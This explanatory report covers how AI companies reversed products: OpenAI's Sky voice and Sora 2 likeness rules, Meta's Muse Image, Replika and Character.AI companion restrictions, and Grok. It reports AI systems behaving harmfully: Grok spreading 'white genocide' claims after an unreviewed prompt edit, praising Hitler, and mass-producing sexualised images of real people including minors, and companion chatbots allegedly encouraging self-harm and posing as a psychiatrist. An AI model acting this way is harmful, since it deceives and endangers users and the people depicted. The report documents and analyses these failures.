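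Customers had been able to use Sky for 237 days when OpenAI suspended it. The suspension came 6 days after the demonstration and 4 days after OpenAI began talking to Johansson's team. The 6-day figure is the better measure of OpenAI's response time, because the public comparisons with Johansson mostly began with the demonstration. According to Popular Science's *OpenAI pulls ChatGPT voice that’s totally ‘not an imitation of Scarlett Johansson’*, most users had not minded, or even noticed, any resemblance in 2023.

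The suspension removed a voice that had been in ChatGPT for almost eight months and left the other four in place. The new, more expressive voice mode shown in the demonstration was not yet available to customers; OpenAI planned to release it in the following weeks. OpenAI called the suspension a pause but gave no date for Sky's return.

### Characters, historical figures and actors in Sora 2

When OpenAI launched its Sora 2 video model and app on 30 September 2025, it set different rules for fictional characters, the dead and the living. Each rule drew complaints within three weeks.

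| Subject | Rule at launch | Change in October 2025 | What stayed available |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copyrighted characters | Allowed unless the owner opted out | On 3 October, Altman promised controls closer to opt-in | Characters whose owners allowed them |
| Martin Luther King Jr. | Allowed without his estate's consent | On 16 October, OpenAI blocked new videos of him | Other historical figures, unless their representatives objected |
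| Living people | Allowed only with consent | On 20 October, OpenAI announced stronger safeguards | People who had opted in |

Users immediately made videos of SpongeBob SquarePants, Pikachu and Mario with Sora 2. One showed SpongeBob as a dictator giving a speech, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Is Going To Let Copyright Holders Opt Out of Sora 2*. Cartoon Brew, an animation news site, reported that talent agencies and studios had warned their clients to opt out, and that legal experts predicted copyright suits if OpenAI kept the opt-out policy. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the major Hollywood studios, complained that infringing videos had "proliferated" on Sora and across social media.

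In *Sora update #1*, Altman promised copyright owners "more granular control" over their characters, including the power to forbid their use altogether. Free Malaysia Today's *OpenAI to boost content owners' control for Sora AI video app* (2025) dates his post to Friday 3 October, three days after the launch. Those three days are the time OpenAI took to announce the restriction, which Altman said would come "soon". He also warned that some forbidden videos might still get through. A user might, for instance, describe a character without naming it.

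Altman wrote that OpenAI had discussed these questions at length before launch. If so, it probably expected the objections and chose opt-out anyway. He said many owners were excited about "interactive fan fiction" and wanted to decide how people used their characters. He also planned to share revenue with owners who allowed their characters to be used. Because OpenAI wanted studios as business partners, they had leverage beyond the threat of a lawsuit.

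The videos of Martin Luther King Jr. raised a different problem, since he could neither consent nor complain. NPR (2025) describes fake videos in which King stole from a grocery store, sped away from police and perpetuated racial stereotypes. His estate complained, and late on Thursday 16 October, 16 days after Sora 2's launch, the estate and OpenAI announced that the company was blocking videos of him. OpenAI's response took less than 16 days, because users first had to make the videos and other people had to notice them. According to TheWrap's *OpenAI Pauses Sora 2 Depictions of Martin Luther King Jr*, OpenAI acted only after the estate's request.

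In a statement published by CP24 (2025), a Canadian news channel, OpenAI recognised "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures but said it believed that public figures and their families should ultimately control how others use their likeness. Estates and authorised representatives could now ask it to block depictions of a figure. This is still an opt-out system, so it protects a historical figure only if somebody with the authority to object knows about Sora and asks.

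Requiring permission for every historical figure has drawbacks. Many have no estate, and relatives with a veto could prevent fair criticism or satire. A complete block on King also stops a teacher from making a respectful video of the 1963 March on Washington. OpenAI could have tried to block only degrading scenes, but that would have required a system to judge each request, and the estate had already seen the existing safeguards fail. Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* found it unclear whether OpenAI meant to restore videos of King, though the company's wording suggested that it did. OpenAI closed the app about six months later.

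OpenAI's strictest rule covered living people, whose consent it had required from the start. But when Sora 2 launched, users could still generate the face and voice of Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*. Cranston told SAG-AFTRA, which published a joint statement on 20 October with him, OpenAI, two large talent agencies and an agents' association (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). In it, OpenAI expressed regret for what it called unintentional generations and promised to strengthen its safeguards. The company therefore described its October change on celebrity videos as better enforcement of its existing consent rule.

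The parties also agreed to support federal legislation on digital replicas. According to TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails*, OpenAI committed to working with the union and the agencies on its safeguards. Cranston thanked the company for improving them. Outsiders cannot tell from this how often the new safeguards failed, and the parties who negotiated the joint statement all had reasons to present the dispute as resolved.

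Studios made similar complaints in February 2026 about Seedance 2.0, a video generator from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. ByteDance promised stronger safeguards against unauthorised use of characters and likenesses. As with Altman's post, the date of the promise may not be the date the company started blocking anything.

### Meta's Muse Image and public Instagram accounts

Unlike OpenAI with Sora, Meta used an opt-out system for ordinary people's faces. On 7 July 2026, it released Muse Image, the first image generator from its Meta Superintelligence Labs division. One feature let users name any adult's public Instagram account in a prompt, and Meta AI would use that account's photos to make a new picture.

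Meta excluded private accounts and those of users under 18. Everyone else was included unless they turned the feature off in their settings. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reports that Meta did not notify people when someone made a picture of them. Meta also would not delete existing pictures of people who later opted out, according to MacRumors' *Stop Others Using Your Instagram Photos in AI Prompts*.

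Organisations that represent performers quickly criticised the feature. On 8 July, Creative Artists Agency, whose clients include Beyoncé and Dua Lipa, called on Meta to let people opt in. The next day, SAG-AFTRA told its members and all other Instagram users to opt out. The union said anything less than a clear opt-in was "unacceptable" (Bueno Rebolledo and Dey, *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*). The actor Hannah Einbinder urged her followers to turn the feature off, and privacy groups objected too.

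Meta first defended its design. According to Tubefilter's *Meta’s latest feature uses Instagram content for AI fodder* (2026), a spokesperson said the company had built in strong controls "from day one" and that adults could opt out with "just a couple clicks". Meta also told Axios that the tool had protections against violent, sexual or defamatory pictures of real people. These protections did not address the critics' main objection, which was to strangers using people's faces without permission, even in a harmless party invitation.

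On 10 July, Alexandr Wang, the head of Meta Superintelligence Labs, told Axios that the company was being "thoughtful" about its next steps. Later that day, Meta withdrew the feature and added a note to its original announcement, *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), conceding that the feature had "missed the mark". Meta posted the announcement at 11:05 Pacific time on 7 July and the note at 15:45 on 10 July, just over three days later and about two days after CAA's statement. It may have switched the feature off slightly before it published the note.

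Meta removed only the feature that drew on other people's accounts, though some reports describe this as the withdrawal of Muse Image. Users could still generate pictures, edit their own photos, upload photos to combine them, and apply more than 30 new effects to Instagram Stories. In its announcement, Meta mentioned no check that the people in an uploaded photo have agreed, so a user may still be able to save someone's picture from Instagram and upload it. Removing the feature made it less convenient to use other people's pictures and ended Meta's active encouragement of doing so.

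Meta did not disclose how many pictures people made with the feature in those three days or how many accounts they drew on, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. The withdrawal also did not settle what else Meta may do with public posts. Singh, in *What was Meta's Muse AI, the feature pulled days after its launch?*, notes that Meta continues to develop its other AI products under its existing policies.

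### Unequal protection for famous and ordinary people

OpenAI's policy for Sora gave all artists, performers and individuals the same right to decide whether others could simulate them, according to *Bryan Cranston, SAG-AFTRA and OpenAI address AI likeness issue in Sora 2*. When the safeguards failed, Cranston had a union that could get the company's attention, and two of Hollywood's biggest agencies negotiated alongside it. An ordinary person with the same complaint would probably have had to use a reporting form.

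Famous people also have better ways of finding copies. In December 2024, CAA became the first partner to test YouTube's tools for detecting AI likenesses. Its archive, the CAA Vault, holds scans of clients' faces, bodies, movements and voices, and it charges them a fee to take part. Most people have no such service and may never learn that an AI likeness of them exists. Even a large company can be slow to notice misuse of its own material. PPC Land reports that in June 2026 the outdoor retailer REI took roughly a week to notice that Meta's advertising software had deformed a bicycle in one of its Instagram advertisements, after Meta had enrolled REI in an AI tool without its knowledge.

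An image model can depict Martin Luther King Jr. from his name alone, but it has too little information about most private people to do the same. Muse Image removed this protection by connecting a name to a collection of photos, and a blocklist of famous names would not have restored it.

This may help explain why the Muse Image reversal protected people more evenly than the King block did. OpenAI could satisfy the King estate by blocking King alone, leaving other historical figures available until somebody objected. Meta could have exempted only CAA's clients, but CAA and SAG-AFTRA were demanding a different default for everyone, and Meta removed the feature. Millions of people who had never complained gained the same protection as Beyoncé. But they depended on organisations whose first duty was to performers, and which may not object to a feature that harms only private individuals.

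Studios had the most control. They could cite drawings and films they owned, and OpenAI offered to share revenue with them if they let people use their characters. Meta's announcement offered Instagram users no payment for the use of their photos. Publicity rights can also cover private individuals, but a person whose image has no market value may recover too little to pay for a lawsuit.

Some users and campaigners have acted together to challenge Meta's collection of biometric data. In a press release carried by Orange Leader, plaintiffs' lawyers describe a suit accusing Meta of extracting biometric data from people's images and using them in AI models including Muse Image. A court may take years to decide these allegations. After Meta withdrew the Instagram feature, nearly 40 organisations signed Public Citizen's letter *Meta Must Put Consent Before AI Data Collection*, which urges the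 company to obtain clear consent before collecting biometric information. They were also worried about AI glasses, which can record bystanders who have no account and therefore no setting to change.

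## Companion chatbots that lost intimate or open-ended features

A *companion chatbot* is an AI system designed for a continuing personal relationship with its user, as a friend, romantic partner or mentor. Two of the best-known services, Replika and Character.AI, removed features that some users had built such a relationship around. Both companies were under pressure over risks to children. Removing the features could itself hurt users, whereas most of the people who had complained about Sora's videos lost nothing when OpenAI restricted it.

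### Why a changed chatbot can feel like a lost person

Replika, which launched in 2017, gives each user a customised avatar to talk to. Subscribers could choose whether it was a friend, partner, spouse, sibling or mentor. Roughly half of all users had a romantic relationship with theirs, according to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024). The app answers immediately, at any hour, and seems to care about what the user has said. Many of its users have few friends offline or are going through a hard time.

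In psychology, *attachment* is a person's bond with someone they turn to for safety and comfort. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) cites research in which lonely or distressed people formed such bonds with chatbots that offered encouragement and emotional support. The chatbot can't return the attachment, and the company that runs it can change it overnight.

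A change in behaviour can matter more than a change in appearance. De Freitas and colleagues draw on earlier experiments in which people relied mainly on moral character and personality to judge whether someone was still the same person. A companion that suddenly refuses affection may seem like a stranger even if it keeps its name, face and chat history. Replika users called their companions "lobotomized". Grief researchers call this an *ambiguous loss*, in which the person is neither fully present nor fully gone.

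Poonsiriwong and colleagues coded about 800 posts from chatbot communities on Reddit. Many users thought of the companion as separate from the company that ran it, and some believed the companion was still intact behind the new restrictions. Users who thought the change could be undone tended to keep trying to repair the companion, sometimes in a cycle they recognised as harmful. Those who thought the change was final were more likely to reflect on the loss and move on.

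### Replika and the Italian order

On 2 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Replika's American developer, Luka, to stop processing the personal data of users in Italy. The order took effect as soon as Luka received it. It followed press reports about risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people, according to JD Supra, a legal news site.

The regulator objected that Replika had no mechanism for checking ages. According to Lincoln Daily News' *Italy bans U.S.-based AI chatbot Replika from using personal data*, it also argued that an app that intervenes in a user's mood could increase the risks for people who are still developing or emotionally fragile. It said Luka could not legally base its use of children's data on a contract, because a minor can't sign one. Luka had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its annual worldwide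 turnover.

Luka tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play, a paid feature, for users everywhere. De Freitas and colleagues date the change to 3 February, the day after the order. Luka did not warn users. When they tried to start a sexual scene, their companions replied, "let's change the subject". Many users did not know why the change had happened or whether it would last. Moderators of a Reddit community for Replika users posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

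The order explains when Luka removed the feature better than it explains why Luka chose that response. It covered only users in Italy, but Luka removed the feature for paying adults in every country. Removing it also did not give Luka a legal basis for using people's data. The company may have wanted to avoid similar orders elsewhere, or found a single worldwide rule easier to manage.

On 24 March, 49 days after the removal, Luka let only users who had joined before 1 February return to the earlier version of their companion, including the role-play. The cut-off made sense as a response to distress, since only existing users had lost anything, but it was irrelevant to protecting children because a join date doesn't reveal a user's age.

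In May 2025, more than two years later, the Garante announced a €5 million fine against Luka. Reuters' *Italy's data watchdog fines AI company Replika's developer $5.6 million* (2025) reports that Luka was fined partly because it had lacked a legal basis for processing users' data and had no system to keep children out. According to L'Unione Sarda's *Replika Chatbox, huge fine from the privacy guarantor*, the authority also found Replika's newer age check deficient and opened a separate inquiry into how Luka had trained its model. None of these grounds for the fine concerned the users who had lost their companions' affection. The Garante noted that Luka was contesting the fine in court.

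### How De Freitas and colleagues measured the reaction

De Freitas and colleagues ran five studies, two on how attached users were and three on how they reacted to a change. Scores for mourning are out of 100.

| Study | Participants or data | Task or comparison | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 101 Replika users | Rate their relationships with Replika, people, an app and a brand | Replika scored above a close friend and below a close family member |
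| 2 | 120 Replika users | Imagine losing Replika and six other things | Mourning: 64 for Replika, 75 for a pet, 47 for a favourite brand |
| 3 | 12,793 Reddit posts by 3,784 users | Compare posts before and after 3 February 2023 | Negative posts rose from 23 to 141 a day |
| 4 | 320 users of companion apps | Imagine an update that makes the companion cold | Mourning: 51, against 8 with no change |
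| 5 | 302 users of companion apps | Imagine an update that makes the companion more capable | Mourning: 21 for better language skills, 40 if it also loved hundreds of other users, 14 with no change |

Of the five studies, only the third measured reactions to a real removal. Users posted about four times as often afterwards, so the number of negative posts would have risen even if the mood had stayed the same. The share of negative posts is more informative, and it rose from about 25% to 38%. De Freitas and colleagues compared this with the same weeks of 2022, when the daily share barely changed, and with another Replika update in June 2023, after which it fell slightly.

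Posts containing phrases that suggested poor mental health, such as "I feel alone", rose from 4 before the removal to 63 after it, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts. Posts containing the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321. A refund request can come from a grieving user or from a customer who lost something they paid for, so the two counts measure different kinds of complaint.

The software that sorted the posts by emotion made mistakes. Two of the researchers read 100 posts it had labelled sad and found explicit sadness in 65, and only 40 linked that sadness to the loss of the companion. People who post in a Replika community are also probably more attached than the average user. De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that the third study cannot establish cause, although the sharp change on a known date makes it hard to think of another explanation for most of the anger.

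The fourth and fifth studies can establish cause because the researchers randomly assigned people to scenarios, but the participants only imagined the updates. The fourth also tested Luka's eventual remedy of letting users return to the old version. When participants read that they had this option, mourning after a cold update fell from 51 to 39, still far above the 16 among people who had the same option but whose companion had not changed. If real users react similarly, Luka's decision in March relieved only some of the distress.

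The fifth study by De Freitas and colleagues shows that a company can upset users while improving its product. They argue that the reaction depends on whether users feel they have lost the original companion. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) reports that they later examined the launch of GPT-5, when some ChatGPT users lost the GPT-4o model they were attached to.

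### Character.AI's restrictions on teenagers

Many of Character.AI's characters are based on celebrities or fiction, and the company marketed the service as safe for anyone 13 or older. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, took his own life following long conversations with its chatbots. She alleged that the product was negligently designed and had emotionally and sexually abused him. The company argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the claim, but the judge let the case continue, according to Futurism's *Billion-Dollar AI Company Gives Up on AGI*.

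Character.AI restricted teenagers in steps. Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, describe three:

- a separate version for teenagers, which limited romantic, mature and other sensitive conversations
- a cap of two hours of open-ended chat a day
- the end of open-ended chat for everyone under 18

In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would remove teenagers' access to open-ended chat, in which the user and the character can take the conversation anywhere. It completed the change by 25 November, about 13 months after Garcia filed her lawsuit. Teenagers kept access to other parts of the service, and the company promised them more structured ways to use its characters, such as making stories and videos.

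A filter on romantic content can remove explicit scenes, but a long, affectionate conversation that never becomes explicit may still make a lonely teenager dependent on the chatbot. This weakness helps explain the later removal of open-ended chat, which deals with both problems but also stops harmless conversations.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues call the ban on minors "much-needed", but report that several users described it as "absolute hell". Before the ban, users were often dissatisfied when they thought Character.AI or Replika had tightened limits on sexual, violent or emotionally intense role-play, according to *Technically Love* (2026), an analysis of Reddit posts about romance with AI. Some complained that they didn't understand the companies' moderation policies.

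### How the lawsuits ended

In early 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several suits by families whose children had died by suicide or harmed themselves. Google was involved because in 2024 it paid a reported $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and hired its founders. dpa-AFX's *Character.ai Files For Chapter 11 Bankruptcy* (2026) lists five settled cases. Because of the settlements, no court in those cases decided whether the chatbots had caused the deaths.

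Kentucky's attorney general alleged in January 2026 that the chatbots had "preyed on children and led them into self-harm", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Pennsylvania sued in May over a chatbot that allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist. The ban on open-ended chat could not settle either dispute, because a company is still responsible for what its product did before a restriction, and a chatbot that poses as a psychiatrist can mislead adults too.

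### Age checks

A teenager can get past a weak age check, but a strict one may lock out adults or require them to give identity documents to a service that already stores their private conversations.

The evidence on how well these age checks perform is poor. In 2025, the Garante found Replika's age check still deficient, two years after Luka had strengthened it. For Character.AI, the strongest sign of quality is indirect. In 2026, Disney sought a licence to the company's technology, including its moderation and age-detection systems, according to the Russian-language report *Disney наняла сотрудников Character.AI и хочет получить её технологии* (2026). Disney presumably valued the technology, but its interest doesn't show how many teenagers passed as adults or how many adults the system wrongly excluded.

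### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026), almost 11 months after it ended open-ended chat for minors. It filed under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating under a court's supervision. The evidence that losing its teenage users caused the bankruptcy is weak.

Futurism reported before the ban that Character.AI had always struggled to generate revenue. Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* cites court papers that linked losses of $8–9 million a month to the cost of computing power and AI specialists. The chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". The Russian report adds that, according to the court papers, lawsuits and regulatory risk had discouraged potential buyers and investors.

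The ban may still have contributed to the bankruptcy by reducing the number of users. Poonsiriwong and colleagues put monthly users at 20 million in 2025, and Mint reports roughly 12 million active users at the time of the bankruptcy. But the two figures may count different things, and neither source reports how many of the users who left were minors or how many had paid. The restriction could also have helped the company's finances by lowering its computing bill and exposure to new lawsuits.

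On 2 December, Character.AI announced that a new company called Smirks and Pangs had won the auction for the app. Its bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*, and Disney was to pay $20 million for a technology licence and some other assets. Adults would keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. The buyer would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

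State attorneys general opposed the sale of user data, including children's chat records. Excluding the under-18 accounts answers part of this objection, but it depends on the company's age check, because the data of any teenager classified as an adult would still be transferred. Geoghegan (2026), in *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*, reports that on 3 December the attorneys general asked the judge to delay the hearing on the sales by seven days.

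### Lawsuits, regulators and statutes

Companies facing several kinds of pressure at once rarely say which one made them act. The order of events can rule some explanations out.

| Date | Pressure | Company's step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2023 | The Garante orders Luka to stop using Italian users' data | Luka removes erotic role-play about a day later |
| February–March 2023 | Replika users protest | Luka restores role-play for older accounts on 24 March |
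| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI | Character.AI adds limits for teenagers, and a year later announces the end of open-ended chat |
| October 2025 | California enacts SB 243, a law on companion chatbots | Character.AI makes its announcement in the same month |
| January 2026 | Kentucky accuses Character.AI of harming children | Meta suspends its AI characters for teenagers in the same month |
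| July 2026 | Chinese rules on humanlike AI take effect | Some Chinese services have already disabled humanlike agents |

Replika is the clearest case of a product changing immediately after a regulator's order. Character.AI announced the ban a year after the lawsuit, and by then it was also facing regulatory pressure. A coalition of 46 US states and territories also investigated the company. Officials from 40 states claimed that its bots had encouraged minors to conceal self-harm and to hurt their parents, which the company disputes.

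SB 243 is a weaker explanation for Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors than its date suggests. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, after the ban was fully in place. It requires companies to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users and to remind minors to take breaks, but it does not forbid minors to talk to companion chatbots. Character.AI went further than the law required, perhaps because it expected stricter laws or wanted to show courts and regulators that it had acted.

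Do and colleagues classify the restrictions on minors at Character.AI and Meta as decisions based on the companies' own safety judgement, but they write in their introduction that the Character.AI ban followed "intense legal and regulatory pressure". The difference probably arises because they coded the reasons from official announcements and news coverage, and companies have an interest in presenting forced steps as voluntary. Both descriptions can be true, because a lawsuit can convince managers that a product is unsafe.

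Meta's suspension came about two months after Character.AI's ban took full effect. Character.AI had shown that a large service could cut teenagers off, which would have made it harder for Meta to argue that doing so was impractical. The suspension covered characters with invented personalities. Meta AI, the company's general assistant, is a separate product, though Do and colleagues note that people can use it for companionship too.

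In China, some services disabled humanlike agents before the known start date of a new rule, apparently to comply with it. Character.AI imposed its ban although no law specifically required it. A deadline gives a company time to warn its users, but Luka used almost none of the 20 days it had under the Italian order.

### Protecting minors without an abrupt loss

The first argument for restricting minors is the severity of the alleged harm, which includes death. Several families reported similar patterns of long and secretive use. Teenagers who were not involved in lawsuits have also described problems. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) examines posts by teenagers who felt they relied too much on Character.AI. Their most common reason for wanting to cut down was gradually realising how badly the app had affected their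 lives. One described spending more than ten hours a day on it.

Some of these teenagers stopped using the app because new restrictions had made it less enjoyable, and others because they had begun spending more time with other people. The first reason suggests that restrictions can reduce users' reliance on a chatbot. But teenagers who post about overreliance are not typical, and their posts are not enough to determine whether the November 2025 ban reduced self-harm or only led users to switch to another service.

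The broadest evidence on distress comes from Do and colleagues, who collected 30 cases from February 2023 to May 2026 in which a company changed or ended a chatbot that people used for companionship. Half the cases involved safety or compliance with rules. In 20 cases the company gave no adequate warning, and in 22 it offered no practical help, such as a way to save conversations.

For 19 of these cases, the researchers analysed about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before the change to 14 days after it. Software estimated what share of each day's posts expressed anxiety, stress, loneliness, depression or suicidal thoughts. They also tracked Reddit communities about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, in order to allow for events that affected everyone. In simplified form, their model for day t is:

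expected distress = baseline + trend × t + control communities + D × (θ + ψt)

D is 0 before the change and 1 from the day it happens, so θ measures the immediate jump, and ψ measures whether distress then rises or falls relative to the earlier trend. The model uses the logarithm of the odds, so a θ of 0.109 for suicidal expression multiplies the odds by e^0.109, an increase of 11.5%. If 2% of posts expressed suicidal thoughts before a change, about 2.2% would immediately afterwards.

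The odds of posts expressing anxiety rose by 10.1%, and the odds of posts expressing stress rose by 5.8%. The odds for stress then fell by about 0.4% a day, which would erase the increase in roughly two weeks. The estimate for suicidal expression is less certain, because its 95% interval includes a small decrease.

Outcomes depended more on how much of the relationship the change interrupted. Do and colleagues compared changes that removed or severely limited something the relationship depended on, such as intimate conversation or the companion itself, with changes that left it in place. The odds of suicidal expression rose 46% more in the first group, although the plausible range is 10% to 91%. The odds of lonely posts rose 49% more where the company offered no practical help than where it offered some.

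These results describe what communities wrote, not whether individuals became ill. The researchers mostly chose cases that had already provoked visible complaints, which would make the average reaction look stronger. They found no clear difference for changes that affected children or other vulnerable people, but the cases were too few to offer much reassurance about how teenagers cope.

On this evidence, the argument for keeping minors out of open-ended companion chat is stronger than the argument for removing a feature from adults without notice. The possible harm to minors is more severe, and much of the distress that Do and colleagues measured seems to ease with time. But even a brief increase in suicidal expression is a serious drawback when the restriction is meant to prevent suicide.

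A company can reduce the harm to users by changing how it removes a feature. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, cited by Do and colleagues, people felt less loss when they had been warned that a conversation with an AI would end, especially if they were strongly attached. Character.AI gave its teenage users about a month's notice and limited their daily use before the cut-off, while Replika gave its users no warning. Companies can also let people save their conversations, offer mental health support and arrange a farewell with the companion.

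Luka's remedy of restoring the old version is much harder to justify for minors, since it would bring back the risk that led to the restriction. It could also keep a teenager hoping for a companion's return. Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend a clear ending, with the companion first helping its user practise skills for human relationships. They have designed prototypes of such endings but have not shown that the endings work. Support from a person is safer for a teenager in crisis.

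## Three reversals of Grok's behaviour

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, reversed the behaviour of its chatbot, Grok, three times in nine months. These reversals are easier to compare than the responses of Replika and Character.AI, whose different owners and regulators make it impossible to tell how much of each response depended on the company. The first two times, Grok had produced offensive text, and xAI corrected the problem within about two days. The third time, users were making sexualised pictures of real people, including children, and xAI took more than a week to impose even a partial limit.

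Grok replies publicly on X, the social network that xAI owns, when users tag its account in a post. People can also use it in a tab on X or through a separate app and website. SpaceX, which Musk also runs, bought xAI in February 2026, so recent lawsuits name SpaceX.

### The "white genocide" replies of May 2025

On 14 May 2025, Grok's X account began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" made to the system prompt early that day, according to The Decoder (2025). The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the edit bypassed xAI's review process.

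xAI published this explanation on 16 May, after correcting the prompt, so its response took about two days at most. It said it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change (IT-Online reproduces the statement). It also promised stricter checks on employees' edits and a round-the-clock team to catch bad answers that automated systems missed.

xAI had given a similar excuse in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources. Two such edits in three months suggest that the company had weak control over who could change the prompt. The fault itself was easy to repair, because removing the instruction removed the behaviour.

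### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

Over the 4 July weekend, xAI added a line to Grok's published prompt telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). By Tuesday 8 July, Grok's X account was praising Adolf Hitler and making generalisations about people with Jewish surnames. xAI deleted posts and paused the account's replies that evening, though users could still talk to Grok privately, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*.

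In its apology, xAI blamed a different change. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes the company as saying that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July accidentally brought back old instructions. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, and another told it to understand the tone and context of what it was answering. Grok then echoed the posts around it, including extremist ones.

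The update ran for 16 hours, about as long as Tay did. In both cases, the response time was shorter than the full run. Afterwards, xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

Because of the promise made in May, outsiders could read the "politically incorrect" line for themselves. But they could not inspect the code that xAI blamed, so they could not tell how much each change contributed.

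xAI called the fault "independent of the underlying language model", according to The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy*. On 12 July, however, Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (quoted by Maginative). Both statements could be true if the code set off the outburst and the training made the model susceptible. In that case, xAI removed the trigger in July but left the model susceptible.

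### Sexualised edits of real photographs

xAI had added a "Spicy Mode" for adult content in August 2025, according to TechSpot. In late December, X users began replying to other people's photos with requests that Grok remove the person's clothes or put them in a bikini. Grok posted the results publicly.

The requests surged on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds over the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

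On 2 January, Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) reported that the pictures included minors. X first responded officially the next day, after nearly a week of backlash, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). X threatened users who made illegal content with suspension and legal consequences but announced no change to Grok.

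The restrictions came in stages.

| Date | Restriction | What stayed open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8–9 January 2026 | Grok's X account makes and edits images only for paying users | The standalone app, free of charge |
| 14 January 2026 | The account stops editing real people into revealing clothing, for all users; X also blocks the generation of such images in countries where they are illegal | The standalone app and website |
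| By October 2026 | The standalone service blocks pornographic images for people in the UK | The same images elsewhere, where no local restriction applies |

If complaints began around 28 December, X took about 11 days to impose its first limit, and 17 days to block these edits on the public account.

Belanger (2026), in *X’s half-assed attempt to paywall Grok doesn’t block free image editing*, reported that free editing was still possible on X after the first limit, and that news outlets had treated Grok's automated replies about subscriptions as a company announcement. The British prime minister's office called the limit "insulting" to victims, saying it made the creation of unlawful images "a premium service" (Citizen Digital's *Grok limits AI image editing to paid users after nudes backlash*).

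### How many images Grok made

Three groups estimated the scale from samples of Grok's posts on X: Conger and colleagues at the New York Times; AI Forensics, a European research group whose findings appear in Bouchaud (2026), *Grok Unleashed*; and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that Musk had sued in 2023. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the CCDH's counts.

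| Group | Sample | Method | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Forensics | 20,000 images, 25 December–1 January | An AI model sorted them; a person checked 100 | 53% showed people in minimal attire; 2% showed someone who looked 18 or younger |
| New York Times | 525,000 images, 1–7 January | Two AI models sorted them; people checked a selection | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
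| CCDH | 20,000 random images, 29 December–8 January | AI-assisted sorting | 65% were sexualised, or 3.0 million of 4.6 million; about 23,000 showed children |

The totals differ mostly because the New York Times counted only women, while the CCDH also counted men and children and treated any revealing clothing, including swimwear, as sexualised.

The figure for children is the least certain, because the CCDH found only 101 such images in its sample. Scaling up gives 101 × 4.6 million / 20,000 ≈ 23,000. Chance could easily have moved the count by 20 either way, so the range is roughly 19,000 to 28,000, before allowing for errors in judging age. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse, but 23,000 is a central estimate rather than a minimum, and the CCDH's category is broader than most legal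 definitions of abuse material.

None of the groups measured consent directly. Bouchaud found that 97.5% of replies tagging Grok were to somebody else's post, but that figure includes ordinary questions. The examples he found by hand are better evidence on consent. Most of the minors in them were teenagers who had posted pictures of themselves, sometimes with a harmless request to Grok, and other users had then asked for sexualised versions.

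The totals also leave out everything people made privately. According to Indicator, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found that people had used the standalone app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13.

### Whether the restrictions worked

The restrictions worked fairly well on Grok's public account. By 13–14 January, the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10%, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). X announced its wider block only on the evening of 14 January, so the paywall or some unannounced filter must have caused much of the fall. After the block, Conger and colleagues reported that Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

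Images already online took longer to disappear. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still accessible on X, and others could be opened at their direct web addresses even after X removed the posts (Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*).

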